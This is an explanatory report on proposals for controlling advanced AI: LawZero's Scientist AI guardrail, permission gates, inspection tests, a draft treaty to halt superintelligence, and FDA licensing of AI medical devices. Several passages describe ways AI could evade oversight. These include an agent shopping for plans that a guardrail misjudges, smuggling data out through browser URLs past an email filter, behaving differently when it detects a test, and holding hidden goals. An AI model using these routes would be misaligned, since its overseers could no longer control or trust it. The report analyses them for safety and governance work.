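| Threshold for each action | Most harms to expect in a million actions | Chance of at least one harm, if the risks are independent |
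|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

These are upper limits, because most actions would carry much less risk than the threshold allows, but they assume that the guardrail's estimates are right. An agent that keeps proposing plans until one passes will tend to find a plan whose risk the guardrail has underestimated. To make the guardrail harder to get round, Bengio and colleagues want it to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, and they would use a stricter threshold when an estimate is uncertain. The harms also may not be independent, because if the guardrail misjudges one kind of action, thousands of copies of an agent could make the same mistake on the same day.

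A stricter threshold prevents more harm but also blocks more useful work, and the people who benefit from the work may not be the people harmed. This makes the threshold a public decision. Bengio and colleagues write that it should reflect "our risk tolerances", but they don't say whose. In LawZero's version, the system's designers decide which outcomes count as harmful. Governments already limit contaminants in drinking water, and they could set thresholds for agents similarly, with a much lower threshold for poisoning a reservoir than for losing a file.

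### What LawZero has built

LawZero has so far mainly published theory. Its research page lists several papers but no released version of Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) gives a non-technical overview of the design, which includes a generator that comes up with ideas and a neutral estimator that judges them.

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published the most detailed safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They argue that training of this kind is very unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to give dishonest answers to many separate questions in a coordinated way. Nothing in its training would encourage that, and the training would penalise the resulting errors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains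 that this formal argument depends on assumptions, and the authors propose experiments to test them. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that include the predictor. LawZero is already researching such agents.

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*, 2025). By August it had raised more than $35 million (Hemmadi, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, 2025). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to CAD $300 million (about US$216 million). The money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026). Nvidia has also donated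 computing resources.

This is a lot of money for a safety organisation but little for training leading models. Anthropic spent more than forty times the Canadian and German sum on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. LawZero would therefore struggle to train a guardrail from scratch that is as capable as the agents it would check. The 2025 paper proposes adapting an existing language model as a cheaper short-term plan. This guardrail could be ready sooner, but the model it is built on would have learned by imitating people, which Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

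Bengio and Sam Ramadori are co-presidents of LawZero, where Bengio leads the science and Ramadori is executive director. According to LawZero, Mila, a Montreal research institute Bengio also founded, incubated the organisation and is now its operating partner. As a non-profit, LawZero has no shareholders who might press it to sell agents. Non-profit status does not give the public a say in the threshold, but the two governments could make outside testing a condition of their funding.

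### Gwern Branwen's objection

Even if Scientist AI works, companies may prefer agents. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, made this argument in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The argument is partly economic, because a tool has to wait for a person at every step. A trading firm whose analysts approve each trade will lose money to a firm whose program trades by itself. Competition therefore pushes companies to remove the person, even if each would prefer to be careful.

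Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing its actions helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem, which sources to search and how to design its successor. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a protein stops working, to within a thousandth of the possible range. A system that chooses each experiment can finish in ten by repeatedly testing the midpoint and discarding half the range, while a system that learns from experiments at random temperatures would need a thousand or more.

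Scientist AI could keep much of this advantage, because it is meant to suggest informative experiments for people to run. But consequence invariance rules out training it on the results of its own actions, as developers now do with many of their best models. Kaplan's figures for three Claude Sonnet models fit Gwern's argument, since the models' scores on capability tests rose even though they hardly improved at predicting text. LawZero has yet to show that a system trained only to explain fixed data can match one that also learns by trial and error. If such a system can't, the guardrail may be less capable than the agents it checks.

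Bengio and colleagues largely accept the economic argument. They write that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can prevent this. They hope that coordination will be easier if people can get most of the benefits of AI without agents. The guardrail is a fallback in case people build agents anyway. A system at least as capable as the agent would have to examine every action, so a company that left out the guardrail would probably have a faster and cheaper product.

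Recent data on demand support Gwern's argument. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein sorted these tools, which are small programs an agent can call, by whether they let the agent read information, analyse it or change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. The share of use that went to tools for changing things rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or a computer.

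Stein measured use by downloads, but had download counts for only about a quarter of the tools and could not see whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it. Software development accounted for 90% of the downloads, so the figures may be a poor guide to hospitals or schools. They also leave out people who use a chatbot without tools. Still, among people who connect AI to other software, demand has moved quickly towards tools that take actions.

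### Ways to get useful action without a general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, offered one answer in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expected advanced AI to take the form of many separate services. When people planned a hospital, one service might draft designs, another might check that the building would stand up, and a third might estimate the cost, while people chose among the results. Each service would have a limited task and budget and would stop when it finished. Some services could develop new ones, so AI could advance quickly without any one system pursuing its own goals across all these tasks.

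Some of the services Drexler describes act within limits, so he can accept that action is useful and still deny that anyone needs a general agent. But somebody has to connect the services, and customers will pay to avoid that work. Stein's figures suggest that customers are choosing general-purpose tools, which let one agent connect the services.

Another proposal, "bounded AI", limits a system to a domain. Developers would aim for abilities strong enough to deliver much of what people hope for from superintelligence but too uneven to cause a catastrophe. For example, they might train a model for drug research without teaching it about politics or persuasion. They would also limit its effects inside and outside the domain and make sure people could interrupt it. This approach requires a good understanding of the domain, so the proposal excludes dangerous fields that people understand poorly,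 including the full automation of AI safety research. It is also hard to apply where the same knowledge can help or harm. Tools for designing proteins and viruses show that a narrow model can be dangerous without acting.

A third approach allows the system to be general but separates its computation from its effects on the world. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its email for sensitive information, but the agent can put the same information into a web address and send it out through the browser. In McCann's design, the agent's program can only request actions, and a single gate checks every request against a list of permissions before carrying it out.

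McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, bases the case for the gate on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science. The theorem implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour will break a given rule. The gate avoids this problem because it only has to check whether a particular request has the required permission, and does not try to predict what the program will do.

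McCann acknowledges that the gate enforces a bad policy as strictly as a good one. Permissions can also be too broad. For example, permission to click anywhere in a browser lets an agent open a news article, but also empty a savings account. The growth of general-purpose tools makes this weakness more serious.

A gate and a guardrail could complement each other, since the gate ensures that every action is checked and the guardrail estimates what a permitted action would do. Bengio and colleagues now plan a similar system, in which any necessary agency would sit in ordinary code that people can audit, and the predictor could block that code's actions. The complete system would be an agent, so Gwern would be partly right even about LawZero's own design.

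### What an inspector would have to test

An inspector asked to certify that Scientist AI is non-agentic could begin with its training records. Consequence invariance is a property of the training process, so the inspector would need to see the data and every signal the developer used to adjust the model. Tests of the finished model are less reliable because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. LawZero's researchers found that language models could detect when someone had disturbed their internal workings, often with perfect accuracy.

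Memory is easier to check. The design requires the system to start afresh with each question, so the inspector could ask the same questions in different orders and on different days and compare the answers. The inspector would also have to look outside the model for stored notes or search indexes that carry information from one question to the next.

To look for hidden preferences, the inspector could ask about events that have already happened. For example, the inspector could ask the system how likely it is that a company falsified its accounts last year, once on the understanding that the shareholders will read the answer and once on the understanding that nobody will. Who reads the answer can't change what the company did, so the two probabilities should be the same. A consistent difference would suggest that the system favours some outcome. Matching answers would be reassuring but would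 not prove much, since the inspector can try only a small fraction of possible questions.

The guardrail's estimates need a separate test, and confirming small probabilities takes a lot of evidence. If 30,000 approved actions cause no harm, the average risk is below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Showing that the risk is below 1 in a million would take three million harmless actions. These actions would also have to resemble the ones that agents will take in future, and nobody can run such trials for catastrophes.

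These tests all examine the system as the developer delivers it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could still turn it into an agent, and a short script would be enough, as it is for a chatbot. The predictor would not change and could still pass every test, so a certificate would also have to cover the surrounding code, the permissions and the list of connected tools.

Keeping such a certificate valid would be hard because the available tools change quickly. Stein found signs of AI help in 62% of the new tool packages published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Regulators could watch for new tools by tracking public downloads, as Stein did for payment tools in a trial with Britain's financial authorities, but that would miss tools that companies build for themselves. The inspector could instead make the certificate lapse whenever someone connects the system to a tool that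 isn't on the approved list. Whoever made the connection would then have to apply for a new certificate, even if the predictor inside had not changed.

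## A draft treaty to halt the path to superintelligence

A licence or compute cap binds only companies in the countries that adopt it. Aguirre wants an international agreement behind his caps but does not draft one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full text in fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. It was produced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the charity that Karnofsky criticised in 2012, when it was called the Singularity Institute.

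The treaty would stop general AI from becoming more capable until people know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. Article I bars states from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory develop it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks its limits on AI development without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

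The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which other states could later join. The council would decide by consensus, so each country would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, approving training runs and adjusting the limits.

### Thresholds a thousand times lower

Article IV forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first submit the code and training data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list.

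By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many, so nobody could recall those. The draft treaty would let people keep using all of these existing models but not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

| Training computation | Draft treaty | Aguirre's compute rules |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free | No report |
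| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval before training | No report |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | Forbidden, with some exemptions | No report |
| 10^25 to 10^27 | Forbidden, with some exemptions | Report |
| Above 10^27 | Forbidden, with some exemptions | Forbidden |

The treaty would therefore ban some models that are too small for Aguirre to ask for a report on their computation. Aguirre can set his cap high because licences and liability deal with dangerous systems below it, while the treaty has no such second layer. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They think a threshold set too high would be far worse than one set too low. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, inspectors would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

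A low threshold also allows for better algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, lowering the limit a thousandfold gains about 3.9 years; at the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues assume, it gains 6.3. Their figures are already a year old. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. After a year of sixfold progress, an equally capable model would need about 7 × 10^23, low enough for inspectors to approve it. The Technical Body could lower the thresholds in response, and in an emergency its director-general could do so alone for thirty days.

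### What stays legal

People could keep using existing chatbots as long as the chips running them were in monitored data centres. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models or robots for particular tasks would be unrestricted if it didn't advance general abilities. The Technical Body could exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the thresholds, even above 10^24 FLOP.

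The treaty does not distinguish tools from agents. A coding agent already on sale could keep writing software with little supervision, although Aguirre would put a capable one in his strictest licensed tier. A new chatbot that only answered questions would be illegal if it took 10^25 FLOP to train.

Scher and colleagues thought it fairly safe to leave the models of the time running, because those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research by much. That is harder to believe now. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A treaty signed today would have to monitor what people do with existing models, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

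### Finding the chips

Under Article V, any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared building that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24, so a hobbyist with a smaller cluster could cross the first but would struggle to reach the second. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. States would update their registers every 90 days and ask permission before moving a chip. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

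Large sites are easy to find. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the heat and the power lines. Inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. Officials would trace sales records to find smaller sites. Few companies make advanced chips, so under Article VI inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to the building where it will run.

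Chips already in circulation are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They also expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find. Article V gives states 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the timetable in the appendix allows two years for the smallest. In two years, a hidden cluster of just under 100 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is six times the legal maximum and more than DeepSeek-R1 needed.

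### Checking what the chips do

After finding the chips, inspectors still have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results match. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off.

One promising check is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than chips that run one, so slow cables can prevent training while still allowing inference. The chips could also enforce a limit themselves. Keep the Future Human describes chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which caps the size of a cluster. These limits would fail if researchers learned to train well over slow connections, so the treaty bans research on distributed training. Reinforcement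 learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because much of its computation goes into generating attempts at a task, which looks like inference.

Aguirre also describes metered permission, in which a chip performs a licensed number of operations and then stops until the regulator sends a new cryptographic permit. The regulator can therefore turn a model off by withholding the next permit. But because the meter only counts operations, a company could obtain permits to serve its customers and use part of the allowance to test better algorithms.

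Chips could also report where they are and shut down if someone moves them. Scher and colleagues rely little on this for now, because current chips would need a software update that owners could refuse, and a determined government could probably defeat the mechanism. Another of Aguirre's methods, attested training, produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation used to train a model. It can show that a declared model is legal, but not that nobody has trained an undeclared one.

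Aguirre believes the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of his controls. Scher and colleagues are less confident. They allow two to five years, based on a 2024 estimate, to develop mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a government. They would keep inspectors in the data centres until then.

Scher and colleagues would let states restrict foreign inspectors' access to military and intelligence sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a project. The draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, with entry within 24 hours and at most 20 a year in any country. The Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. If one of them did, the other would still have its own intelligence services and all the information that the Technical Body collects.

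The draft therefore also relies on insiders to report violations. Article X protects employees, officials and suppliers who do so, and voids confidentiality agreements that would silence them. States would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, because whistleblowers could hardly trust a government they had accused to protect them. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but warn that this could look like paying citizens to turn against their own countries.

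### Restricting research

Controls on chips would weaken every year if algorithms kept improving. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. States would monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest. They would also ban funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

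Scher and colleagues admit that they dislike this part of the treaty, but argue that it is necessary and would affect few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. They expect most researchers to obey the law, so stopping grants and publications alone would slow progress considerably. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a new idea could come from any of them.

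They find a precedent in American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is compatible with free speech. It might have done so in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. A ban on AI research would be harder to defend in court, because universities already teach the field openly.

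Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives a more balanced assessment in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He thinks a committed government could enforce a research ban fairly well at home. Confirming that a rival government has done the same is much harder, because a small research group doesn't need a conspicuous building. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification.

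Carlsmith calculates how soon a secret project could catch up with a leader who had stopped. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If the computation needed falls sixfold each year, those times shorten to about 15 months and two and a half years. Progress would probably slow during a halt, because fewer people would work on it with fewer chips, but nobody knows by how much.

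A surveillance system that could rule out every secret project would be "extremely scary", in Carlsmith's words, and much more so than controls on chips. A less intrusive system would miss some projects, so the halt could not safely last as long. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. That is much shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues want to make possible. Carlsmith expects those first years to be the most valuable for safety research, so even a halt that eventually failed could be worth having.

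### Joining, enforcing and leaving

Carlsmith shows with an example that a country in an AI race may do better by waiting if its rival waits too, so rivals need not always cheat. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Racing is safer for you than waiting if you expect your rival to race, but if you expect your rival to wait, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and few prizes would be worth that. Each country would then want to do whatever it expects the other to do, so credible inspections could be enough to keep both waiting. This reasoning fails if either government thinks the danger is imaginary.

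The treaty also needs other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, others would probably catch up in a couple of years. To encourage countries to join, the treaty would leave members free to buy AI chips for supervised use, while countries that stayed out would face export controls and possibly sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect these incentives to bring in nearly every state. The incentives might not persuade a government that already had its own chips and thought the danger exaggerated.

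When pressure fails, Article XII permits "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any member may take them against members or non-members if there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. They must be a last resort, they must stop when the threat ends, and the attacker may not annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

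Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but several countries that could run a secret AI project have them. A country outside the treaty would also not have promised to accept an attack. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but it works by consensus, so the United States and China could probably each block a ruling against themselves. Carlsmith accepts that inspections may need the backing of a threat of force in case a government expels the inspectors, but warns that using force could start a war between great powers.

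A member may leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it has to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and after leaving it can still be attacked if it tries to build superintelligence. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions, so Scher and colleagues suggest stronger optional measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chips.

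### Power in the hands of the enforcers

The treaty would give two governments authority over the world's AI chips, and other members could not outvote them even on amendments. Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This reply works only if superintelligence would obey its owners, which they doubt. If it would not, the case for the treaty depends on the danger of extinction, which has to be weighed against the danger that the enforcers would abuse their power.

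Carlsmith thinks concentration of power is the main way restraint could do more harm than good. He considers the problem manageable within a country. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve models without controlling them. But no neutral body can play that role between rival powers. Carlsmith worries most about a halt imposed by one country or coalition that has used AI to gain military dominance. The draft treaty avoids this by giving the United States and China equal power, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would have to give up its lead. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit that it could help authoritarian governments.

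### How a halt would end

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt, including years of demonstrated success in making AI safe, expert agreement on the methods and strong controls on misuse. A single project under global monitoring would then proceed with caution. They don't say how much success would be enough. Since the council decides by consensus, either country could keep the halt in place after the other was satisfied.

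Carlsmith prefers letting developers take each further step once they have shown that it is safe. But to get approval, an American company would have to show international reviewers how its system worked, and the US government would assume that any Chinese reviewer might pass the methods on. Those methods could then help the secret projects that the treaty is meant to prevent. Carlsmith sees no complete solution, though he hopes that AI systems might one day check safety claims without revealing the details.

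Waiting also has a downside if safe superintelligence could cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. Even if superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the danger from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Carlsmith finds a reduction of that size easy to believe for the first few years, when researchers can solve the easier problems, but perhaps not for decades. This is a reason not to require near certainty of safety before ending a halt, because the last small reductions in risk could take longer than they are worth.

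He doubts that tools could settle the question. He thinks Aguirre underestimates what people would lose by giving up agents, and that neither a pause nor a tools-only world is likely to be permanent. He treats both as ways to gain time for safety research. He supports serious work on a halt, but disagrees with campaigners who would abandon technical safety research to focus on one.

### Where the politics stood in late 2026

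Scher and colleagues wrote that there was no political will for their treaty. There was public support for something like it, however. As they note, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported it. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for less. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development, but did not yet ask it to slow anything.

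In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress to give measures against the risks time to keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown.

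On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He described six weeks as very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes Amodei's post as a step in the right direction but thinks it does not go far enough.

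Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI, and Amodei proposed that all companies wait 60 to 90 days. These waits would matter more than the single delay because they recur with every model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The effect is modest because researchers would continue working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain, though such forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI will speed up AI research.

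Amodei still rejects a halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, with MIRI's treaty as one possible model. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

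Britain has proposed talks on a much weaker agreement. Also on 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The announced subjects do not include a limit on training.

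## How the United States licenses AI medical devices

Aguirre's licences and the draft treaty are still proposals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has authorised AI products since 1995. Most of them have one limited job, such as marking a possible bleed on a brain scan, and many would count as tools under either Karnofsky's definition or Aguirre's. The FDA's system is therefore the closest thing to a working licensing regime for bounded AI, and it has run long enough for some of its faults to become clear.

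### Intended use and risk

In American law, software is generally a medical device if its intended use, the purpose its maker declares for it, is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. For example, the FDA doesn't regulate a program that measures dark spots in photographs if the company sells it for retouching portraits, but the company needs to satisfy the FDA if it sells the same code for finding melanomas.

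Officials also look at advertisements and other evidence of what a company intends its product to do, so a disclaimer in small print may not be enough. However, a product does not acquire a new intended use merely because the company knows that customers use it in some other way. This protection matters a great deal for companies that make chatbots.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors, and makers can sell most of them without prior review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most AI software. Makers of these devices must meet "special controls", which are requirements written for one type of device, such as a particular kind of accuracy test. Class III covers devices such as pacemakers, for which those controls would not give enough assurance of safety and effectiveness. The class depends on what the device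 is for and what could go wrong, so two products built on the same neural network can be in different classes.

### Three routes to market

Most makers of AI devices use a procedure called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The maker compares its product with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market. The new product must have the same intended use. It can use different technology if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the maker shows with data that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

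A product of low or moderate risk with no predicate can take the De Novo route. The FDA reviews it, creates a new device type and writes the special controls. Later products can then use it as their predicate. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is mainly for Class III devices. The maker has to show that its own product is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials, and cannot rely on the product's similarity to another device.

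The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in its update of 4 September 2026. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, sorted them by route:

| Route | What the maker has to show | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Equivalence to a device already on sale | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | Acceptable risk in a new type of device | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself | 21 | 1.3% |

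The total is approximate, because the FDA finds entries by looking for AI terms in public summaries and warns that the list is incomplete. Authorisations have grown quickly, from 10 AI devices in the first ten years to 253 in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA's AI Medical Device List* (2025) reports 295 for 2025.

Radiology accounted for 1,104 of the 1,451 devices authorised by the end of 2025, or 76%, with cardiology and neurology growing. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found few devices in many specialties that treat large numbers of patients. Radiology suits this kind of regulation unusually well because hospitals already store scans digitally, and a panel of experts can read the same scans to supply the right answers for a test.

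### One device from trial to update

LumineticsCore, first sold as IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. A nurse in an ordinary clinic takes the pictures, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. This is the only decision the software can make, and it doesn't need a doctor to interpret the images.

No comparable device existed, so the maker took the De Novo route. It tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild diabetic eye disease and 89.5% of those without it. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 for adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with the eye disease, and put the new device type in Class II.

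The patient group declared for the software matters as much as the disease. If 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, those accuracy figures imply that the software will refer 175 of them and miss 25. It will also refer 84 healthy people, so about two-thirds of its referrals will be correct. If a clinic used the same software on a group in which only 20 of every 1,000 had the disease, it would refer about 17 of them along with 103 healthy people, and only one referral in seven would be correct.

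In 2020 the FDA cleared a rival product, EyeArt, through 510(k), with IDx-DR as the predicate. EyeArt's maker could work to an established standard instead of having to justify a whole new type of device, as IDx-DR's maker had. This saves work and makes it easier for competitors to enter the market, but a weakness in the first test can also spread to later products.

Updates are a harder problem for AI than for most equipment because developers often want to retrain their models, and a maker normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans, which let makers carry out listed changes without seeking permission each time. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* records that the agency first issued draft guidance on such plans for AI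 in April 2023. The agency finalized the guidance in December 2024.

A plan has three parts. The maker describes the changes it wants to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a maker of retinal software might plan to support a new camera. It would promise to retrain the model on pictures from that camera, test it on images from 1,000 patients who were not in the training data, and release the update only if it still found at least 85% of cases. If the update failed, clinics would keep the old version. Detecting glaucoma, a different eye disease, would fall outside the plan because it would change the software's intended use.

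The maker runs these tests itself, and the FDA does not check each result before release, so a bad update could pass by luck if the plan is careless. If a model slightly below the standard has a 20% chance of passing any one test, a maker that tries ten such models has an 89% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.8^10). The plan needs to specify how many attempts the maker gets and whether it can reuse the same test patients.

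The FDA authorises the whole device, including its inputs, users and instructions, not just the model inside. Connecting the retinal software to a program that scheduled laser treatment would therefore be a new use, even if nobody changed the model.

### How much testing the devices get

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked the FDA's database to a registry of clinical trials and a database of medical papers to look for evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, had a registered prospective trial, which follows patients from the start instead of using old records. Twelve had posted results. Three had been tested on whether patients did better, for instance by living longer or returning to hospital less often.

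The makers of the other 1,323 devices may still have tested them. A maker can often get 510(k) clearance by running its software on stored scans, and a search of this kind can miss trials that don't name the product. But good performance on stored scans doesn't show whether doctors will use the output well. Even the 900-patient trial of the retinal software measured agreement with expert readings, not whether fewer people went blind.

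Lunde partly blames the 510(k) route, because a maker that can show similarity has little financial reason to run a large trial. Lunde also points out that other countries often accept FDA clearance as a reason to use a device. A hospital in a poor country may then rely on software that nobody has tested on patients like its own.

An earlier study of 691 devices, summarised in IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, similarly found that 1.6% cited a randomised trial, fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes, and makers had recalled 5.8%. Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled a total of 182 times, with about 43% of the recalls coming within a year of authorisation. A recall may only mean a software correction, so it need not involve injured patients. Still, a longer trial could often have caught problems that surface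 so early.

It is hard to say whether a recall rate of about 6% is good, because some failures go unreported. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and those rules work tolerably well for obvious failures, such as a pump stopping. But if software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient may discover the cancer a year later and never learn that software was involved, so nobody files a report. Makers also generally have no duty to keep measuring accuracy in the hospitals that buy their products, so a model could get worse after a hospital changed its scanners without triggering a recall.

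The licensing system is therefore better at controlling what companies sell than at finding out whether those products help patients. It does keep records that let outsiders count the gaps in the evidence, whereas Staufer and colleagues could not find comparable records for most commercial AI agents.

### Chatbots and the exempt software around them

*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, by The Medical Futurist, reports that the FDA had authorised no device that used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. Many people ask general chatbots for medical advice, and companies can offer these chatbots without FDA authorisation because they declare no medical purpose for them. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

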